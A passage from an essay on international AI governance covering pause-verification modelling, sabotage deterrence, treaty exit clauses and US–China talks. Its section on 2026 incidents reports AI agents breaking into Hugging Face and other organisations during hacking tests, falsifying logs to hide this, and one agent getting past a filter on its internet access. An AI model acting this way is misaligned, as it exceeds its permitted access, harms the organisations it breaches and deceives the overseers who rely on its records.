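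At the start of the pause, little monitoring is needed to deter a breakout. An intensity of 0.032 makes cheating no better than complying, on average, even though it would expose only 32 per cent of breakouts in time and the rest would succeed. A government that would accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of a breakout succeeding would need an intensity of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. The lower intensity deters only a rival that weighs the odds as the model assumes.

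### Why the window shrinks

During the pause both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and so closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Can cooperation hold? |
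|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can hold only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. A fixed standard for inspectors would fail even earlier. If inspectors had to find any breach within a year, they could take ten months to find one that began in month 12 and still meet the standard, but by then the follower would have overtaken the leader.

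Changing the assumptions moves the date a good deal.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

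If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, but this does not mean that cooperation breaks down. The time left in the pause is then shorter than the catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

Under matched safety research, the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, and applies that reduction to the assumed 10 per cent risk. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for inspectors, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

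The last row of the table matters most for the United States and China. In the main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as research using 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, so it depends heavily on diffusion. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up if it started six months behind. An agreement between such close rivals could not begin at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

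### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rate of diffusion to them. The values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The main example also fixes the other window, the time the follower has to respond to a breakout by the leader, at 12 months. If that window instead shrinks as compute grows, and gaining 12 months' worth of progress gives the leader a decisive advantage, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

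Being overtaken may also not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months, the follower passes the leader's paused systems. But the leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a war.

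Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the exposure it creates, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also leaves out false alarms. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the condition for cooperation holds, since each country may expect the other to race.

The finding that countries have less time to respond later in the pause is more reliable than the dates. In every variant that gave them some time to respond, they had less after two years than at the start. The time shrinks because chips accumulate during the pause, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer.

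### Resuming development

The simplest response to a breakout is to start developing again. In the main example this threat is believable, because restarting is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. But a second racer also makes a catastrophe more likely, so a leader who fears AI enough to have a strong reason to pause may not be able to threaten convincingly to resume. Gan tested this by replacing the assumed risks with those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader preferred to keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The threat became believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research had made a race less dangerous, and cooperation could hold only from then until month 10.4.

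A country that waits too long may have no threat left. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a surprise nuclear attack destroys the enemy's weapons, I the cost of attacking and D the damage from retaliation. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

With I at 1 and D at 100, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 12 when the chance of success is 90 per cent, or 910 when it is 10 per cent. Missiles that can survive an attack reduce its chance of success, so they protect a country even if it gets no warning. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race would have no such protection, because the winner would dominate it completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about such domination apply here too. If those doubts are wrong, other countries have to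 respond before the breakout succeeds.

### Sanctions and chips

According to Finke, some proposed AI agreements would handle violations much as other treaties do, with sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. Finke assumes that great powers would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Even moderate sanctions could help if they were certain. In Gan's main example, if sanctions added 0.3 to the penalty for a cheat exposed in time, the critical window would fall to about 5.9 months and cooperation could hold until about month 23. But sanctions usually work slowly. More than a decade passed between the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear programme and the deal that limited it. A government that expected a decisive lead within a year might decide that it could outlast the sanctions.

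Cutting off chips is a more targeted penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. However, the cheat would begin a breakout with chips it already had. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, for example by guarding algorithms better, lengthens it to 14.9 months. A chip embargo is therefore more useful against a long race than against a breakout already under way.

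Some researchers have proposed a faster method, in which each member of an agreement would hold a digital key to the others' AI data centres and could stop development by withholding it. The method would depend on hardware that a determined government could not tamper with, and one country might use its key in an unrelated quarrel. Finke hopes governments will build such a system but does not assume they will.

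### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence. The threatened sabotage would start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. One possible trigger they suggest for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

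MAIM could operate without a treaty, but it could also back one up. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect violations and stop them. They also think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to build verification systems they would otherwise neglect.

Several critics question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force a determined rival to spend money on protection, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the rival's intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue in the face of such resistance. Their reply makes a better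 case that sabotage would delay a project than that the threat of it would deter one.

The most serious objection is that an attack on American or Chinese data centres could escalate, because it would be an attack on a nuclear power. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke them, and to escalate gradually so that each step warns the other side. Such planning would probably be safer than improvising, but it would also make attacks on a rival's civilian industry a normal part of policy.

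Gradual escalation also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only missiles would be left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But poor security also makes models and methods easier to steal, and in Gan's model faster diffusion shortens the response window, so governments that left their own projects open to sabotage might have less time to sabotage a rival's.

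The other main difficulty is that AI progress is much harder to observe than a nuclear attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear line and an attack that everyone can see coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. It might also miss a new algorithm that mattered far more than the chips. The model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, even though the company was known. To do better, governments would need spies, and a rival could hardly tell whether those spies were checking on its progress or stealing its methods.

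MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that governments can observe dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Its author, David Abecassis, warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier trigger. They add that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. That example is weaker than it looks, because a training breakthrough, unlike a blackout, may not be obvious when it happens.

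Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison has become less encouraging now that Iran has shut out inspectors in response to the attacks. A strike on an AI project could similarly end the inspections that showed what the project was doing. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes that the United States is in the lead and gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He then gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with effective sabotage, and another 60 per cent that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's rough guesses, but they show how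 an outcome that depends on several fairly likely steps can still be unlikely.

Some RAND researchers would rather make a breakout less rewarding. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026). Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). If a country could withstand whatever a rival did with a temporary lead, it would have less need to attack first. But nobody knows how much resilience would be enough against AI that does not yet exist.

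Sabotage would be least dangerous as a last resort within an agreement, where inspectors could supply evidence and governments could try other responses first. But inspections would also give each side a list of targets, and fear of that could keep a government from joining.

### Exit and renewal

Before signing an agreement, governments will want to know how it might end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with a single country that wants to leave.

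Finke considers a ceiling on training compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, that would rise in steps as AI became safer to develop. It is hard to decide when to raise the ceiling. A fixed date is easy to verify, but reaching it would not show that the danger had fallen, and developers could spend the months before it preparing to surge ahead. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the ceiling itself might have prevented them. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's defences is more relevant, but experts do not agree on how to measure it, and governments might reject the verdict of an expert council.

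Finke proposes imposing the limits first and settling the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This reverses the order of the ozone negotiations, which began in 1985 with a convention that required research but no cuts. Governments had time to start that way because ozone depletion was slow.

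Disagreement among members is the weak point. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any member can end the agreement by refusing. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide when to move to the next phase if unanimity proved too difficult, but the United States and China would both insist on belonging to that group.

Limits on compute may also need to tighten. Because algorithms keep improving, a treaty that could only raise its ceiling would gradually stop restraining anyone. Members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote dissenters to tighten its controls, but great powers are unlikely to accept that arrangement for AI. Gan's results also suggest shortening the deadline for inspectors to find a breach as compute grows, or else scheduling an earlier restart. Finke's agreement and the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would each last five years, far longer than the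 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Finke's and Gan's periods are not directly comparable, because Finke's ceiling would allow some progress and Gan's pause would not.

A member could leave Finke's agreement early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months, so the notice period would give members time to respond. If there were no such country, Finke would leave the clause out, because earlier withdrawals from arms treaties caused bitter disputes.

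Other treaties make leaving harder. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, and one country's departure ended the treaty for all. Under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, a country that gives notice during a war remains bound until the war ends.

A four-month notice period is shorter than Gan's critical window, but the other members can respond more easily to an announced departure than a secret one because they can start preparing at once. A country might still break the limits in secret and announce its withdrawal only when it was nearly ready, so inspectors would need full access until the notice period ended.

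## What governments and companies have agreed on AI so far

No agreement in force limits how capable AI systems may be, so breakout and exit are still hypothetical problems for AI. Governments have instead signed declarations, set up advisory bodies and opened lines of communication, and companies have made promises about their own work. The table lists these arrangements roughly in order of how much they require, from most to least.

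| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU's 27 countries | Obey legal duties or risk fines |
| Council of Europe convention | The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others have signed | Protect human rights when using AI, once they ratify and it takes effect |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Write and follow safety policies of their own |
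| White House accord | Six American companies | Set up internal controls and outside audits, with no legal force |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Keep a line open, with no published duty to report anything |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | Nothing beyond discussion |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing, though members test models together |
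| Summit declarations | From 28 to more than 80 countries | Nothing |

### Rules with legal force

The strictest rules come from the European Union. As Scholefield and colleagues note, its AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry "systemic risk". Since August 2025, the law has required their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a company that breaks them can be fined 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. A voluntary code explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused, although it still has to obey the law.

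Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, the EU AI Act uses access to a large market to influence outsiders. But it applies when a company offers a model in Europe, so a company could avoid the Act by training a dangerous model elsewhere and using it only in its own offices. A government could do the same for its army, because the Act exempts military uses.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, wrote the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed immediately. Japan, Canada and Switzerland followed in 2025. China has not signed. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members, and too few had done so by the start of 2026.

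The convention's exemptions matter more than the delay. It leaves out national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. Each country may also either apply the convention's rules to private companies or deal with those companies by "other appropriate measures". A country could therefore ratify the convention without changing how frontier models are trained, which makes the convention a shallow treaty in Downs and his colleagues' sense.

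### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to a scientific report on AI safety, published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the safety commitments listed in the table, and ten governments and the EU agreed to connect their AI institutes.

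The agreement on safety did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, while Britain complained that the statement said too little about national security and practical governance.

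More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It dealt mainly with wider access to AI and its use in development. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The organisers had also renamed the event, from a "safety" summit to an "action" summit in Paris and then an "impact" summit in New Delhi. More countries joined as the declarations required less of them, as also happened with the climate agreements.

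The summits led governments to set up institutes and companies to publish policies that they might otherwise have kept private or never written. It is much harder to find a government that restrained its own AI industry because of a declaration, since none of the declarations contains a duty specific enough for a government to break.

### The United Nations and the institutes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to summarise the evidence each year without recommending policies, and it covers only civilian uses of AI. The dialogue gives every UN member a place to discuss AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American officials called the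 panel an overreach.

The panel could still be useful, because a shared account of the evidence might eventually narrow governments' disagreement about how dangerous AI is, as scientific assessments did for the ozone layer. But the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, has rejected the panel, and much of the best evidence is inside those companies.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia, Kenya and the EU formed a network of state AI institutes in November 2024, without China. Its members have tested models together and compared methods. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from the major American companies before release, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. These tests are the clearest case of a new institution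 changing what companies routinely do. But the institutes generally cannot stop a release, and a company can decline to take part.

Both leading powers have also been gathering partners. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Members of such groups may coordinate well with one another without making an agreement between the groups any easier.

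### The United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warned at the time that the talks would be only talk unless they quickly produced practical measures. No second round followed before Biden left office.

In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it is not legally binding, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems to check compliance. It also required little concession from either side, since no leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. Its main value was to show that the two countries could address one shared danger despite their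 rivalry.

The Trump administration returned to the subject during the president's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Karson and Koh think the American government's view of the risk changed because of Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. The model also worried Chinese specialists.

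On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi accepted the proposal at their Washington summit days later, and both governments confirmed it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which would next meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

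Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate.

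#### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The Chinese account said there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that there was no major breakthrough and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

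The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But the American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. The interview also leaves the extent of the agreement unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to launching a "major military operation".

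A rule about every military decision would cover an air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile faster than a person can react, while a rule about launching major operations would not cover that system or most of the weapons that armies are now developing. Xi's remark about human control makes it plausible that the leaders discussed the subject, but it does not confirm either version. Without a text, each government can later claim that it agreed to the version it prefers.

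Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. His position rules out an international regulator, at least while he is president, but still allows bilateral arrangements that leave each government in charge of its own companies. His officials have been negotiating such arrangements.

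The same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a short declaration on peace. In the text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. The talks have no timetable, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

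As of late November, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the American hosts had narrowed the G20's agenda to subjects such as deregulation, energy and innovation in AI. A new limit on AI therefore seemed unlikely to come out of the summit.

### What an incident channel needs

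An incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, China might think the United States had ordered it, unless American officials could explain quickly and believably what had happened.

The American and Chinese governments can tell each other only about incidents they know of, so each would first have to require its own companies to report serious ones. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, made this point to VOA, and Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. In the case that did most to publicise the danger, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible,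 so if the victim had been Chinese, the American government would have had nothing useful to tell China for a week.

The two governments would also need to agree on a threshold for using the channel. Triolo suggests reporting cases in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. As a made-up example, suppose that companies record 1,000 AI incidents a year, 5 of which could be mistaken for an attack. A low threshold might result in 200 warnings that include all 5, but the officials receiving them might stop paying attention. A high threshold might result in only 4 warnings and miss 3 of the 5.

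Karson and Koh propose three tiers of communication, each with its own procedures, instead of a single threshold. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. This excludes a model that gets slightly worse each month. It also seems to exclude near misses, although these would be useful subjects for the regular exchanges they recommend alongside emergency calls.

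Somebody with technical knowledge has to answer the call, because a diplomat may be able to pass on a message about a malfunctioning AI agent but not judge whether it is plausible or what to shut down. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department could run the American end with the US AI institute, and that China's foreign ministry could work with the Chinese internet regulator. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two countries' leaders.

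Existing hotlines between the United States and China have been slow and unreliable. Officials must give 48 hours' notice for a call on the military telephone link. Calls on the main hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Ruhl gives a more encouraging case from 2020, when the United States reportedly used the military link to assure China that it was not planning a surprise attack.

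Regular contact may make it more likely that someone answers. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. They base it on the two countries' existing military talks about safety at sea. Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, because China has often cancelled military contacts to show displeasure.

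Even a prompt call helps only if the other government believes it. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could describe it as an accident, and an honest government might be unable to prove its innocence. According to VOA, the Hugging Face agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, so a company's own records may not be enough to prove what happened. A full explanation would also reveal what the AI could do and perhaps how the victim's defences had failed. Governments using the channel therefore face a milder form of the trade-off between assurance and exposure that has prevented so much arms control.

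### What companies have promised

The most demanding promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to decide which risks they would consider intolerable and to publish policies for avoiding them. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later.

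Most of the leading companies published a policy by early 2025, some of them late or in draft, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing a basic safety report on it. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its commitments, Google said it was honouring them, and no body existed that could settle the dispute.

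Anthropic went further than most of its rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that promise in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense while others were racing ahead.

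This is close to what the race models predict, and it came from a company founded by people worried about safety. Anthropic presented its position as a stag hunt, saying it would hold back if others did. The change shows how weak a promise by one company is, but not why this one failed, because a company that only wanted to keep selling its products could give the same explanation. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitment not to develop a model with intolerable risks, which made no exception for companies without a lead.

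### The incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

Both companies then stopped some of their work without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past a filter that limited its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. It also shelved a new model planned for release in October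 because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

These pauses are the best evidence that companies can hold back despite competition. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue even though no rival had promised to do the same. But each company was responding to failures of its own systems, which exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. In the terms of the race models, it would have suffered much of the harm from carrying on. The companies also decided for themselves how long to stop, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. A company is under much less pressure to stop when the danger comes from the pace of the whole industry rather than from its own latest accident.

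The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" made a broader call to slow down, as did *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. In March 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an earlier open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

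Amodei proposed three steps: putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that his company had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

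Admitting evaluators was the easiest step for companies to match, because a company can do it without falling behind. Slowing down would have required each company to trust the others, and nobody offered a date, a limit or a way to check. Even willing companies had reason to hesitate, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. The evaluators might later provide the assurance that companies would need before agreeing to more.

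On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Because the companies signed together, one that takes care is less likely to lose business to a less careful American rival. The accord does not address competitors in China, whose progress American companies and officials most often cite as the reason for not slowing down.

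### Did the incidents move governments?

Past scares have sometimes produced agreements quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The American and Chinese governments moved faster, announcing their incident channel less than eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

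The attack cannot have been the original cause, though, because Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May, two months earlier, and researchers were already proposing an incident channel. The summer's incidents probably made the channel easier to approve by giving officials a concrete example of what it was for. Bessent's remarks suggest that their influence was limited. He said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but also that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

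The incidents also did less visible harm than the past crises that led governments to act. SARS killed hundreds of people, and in October 1962 leaders believed that millions might die within days. The break-ins of 2026 mainly affected companies and computer records. Governments could treat them as failures by particular developers, to be handled with better controls and audits, without concluding that the race itself was the problem. Some politicians did conclude that. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but that is not the government's position.

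Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He believes the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content for now if each government explained which risks it saw and what it could do about them at home.

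The Cold War offers some support for starting with small agreements. The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit weapons, but leaders used it in later crises, and in 1971 the two countries agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The 1971 agreement also required notice of some missile launches, and Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI that could include notice of major training runs. The superpowers did not limit their missile launchers until 1972, nine years after the hotline. The same interval, counted from 2026, would put the first limits on frontier AI in 2035.

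## Proposed agreements on frontier AI and the objections to them

Governments might limit AI faster than they limited missiles if they had a workable text ready to sign. Researchers have proposed several agreements, from shared rules on reporting accidents to a single international laboratory. The table compares five designs against the five tests of feasibility.

| Design | Reason to hold back | Participation | Detection | Response | Adaptation |
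|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rules | Members give up little | Open to any country | Companies report on themselves | Mostly embarrassment | Easy to revise |
| Conditional treaty | Only models that fail tests must stop | Needs the United States and China | Chip records and audits | Governments halt the model | Thresholds and tests need constant updating |
| Non-proliferation | Leaders keep their advantage | Leaders and chip suppliers | Tracking of exports | Suppliers cut off chips | Weakens as others learn to make chips |
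| Verified pause | Shared fear of superintelligence | The United States and China, then all countries with many chips | Chip counts, inspections and interviews | Sanctions, then disruption | Needs lower ceilings or limits on research |
| Single developer | A share of the benefits | Every country able to compete | Any large outside project is a violation | Members can block or disable the laboratory | One body changes the rules |

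### Minimum rules and incident reporting

The American research organisation IFP favours steps that would be useful whether or not a larger agreement follows. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying later agreements. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harm from AI, partly because the public and officials may not support limits until they see concrete damage.

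Military AI could be a good place to start. CNAS (2026), an American security research organisation, calls it the most tractable subject for Washington and Beijing because both want to avoid accidental escalation. Misuse is harder to discuss because of distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents. Even for military AI, though, Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in weapons.

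James Lewis, who writes for the American think tank CEPA, would rather amend existing treaties than write new ones for AI. Leaders could promise, for example, not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. But that would only add another promise to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Minimum rules also don't slow the race, since companies can report every accident and still build the next model as fast as possible. Supporters usually reply that small steps prepare for larger ones. This argument is most convincing for verification research, which would let governments impose a ceiling sooner if they later wanted one.

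### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is a treaty that would require audits of developers that use more than an agreed amount of compute. State AI institutes would test each model during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. The government concerned would have to pause the work, but only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

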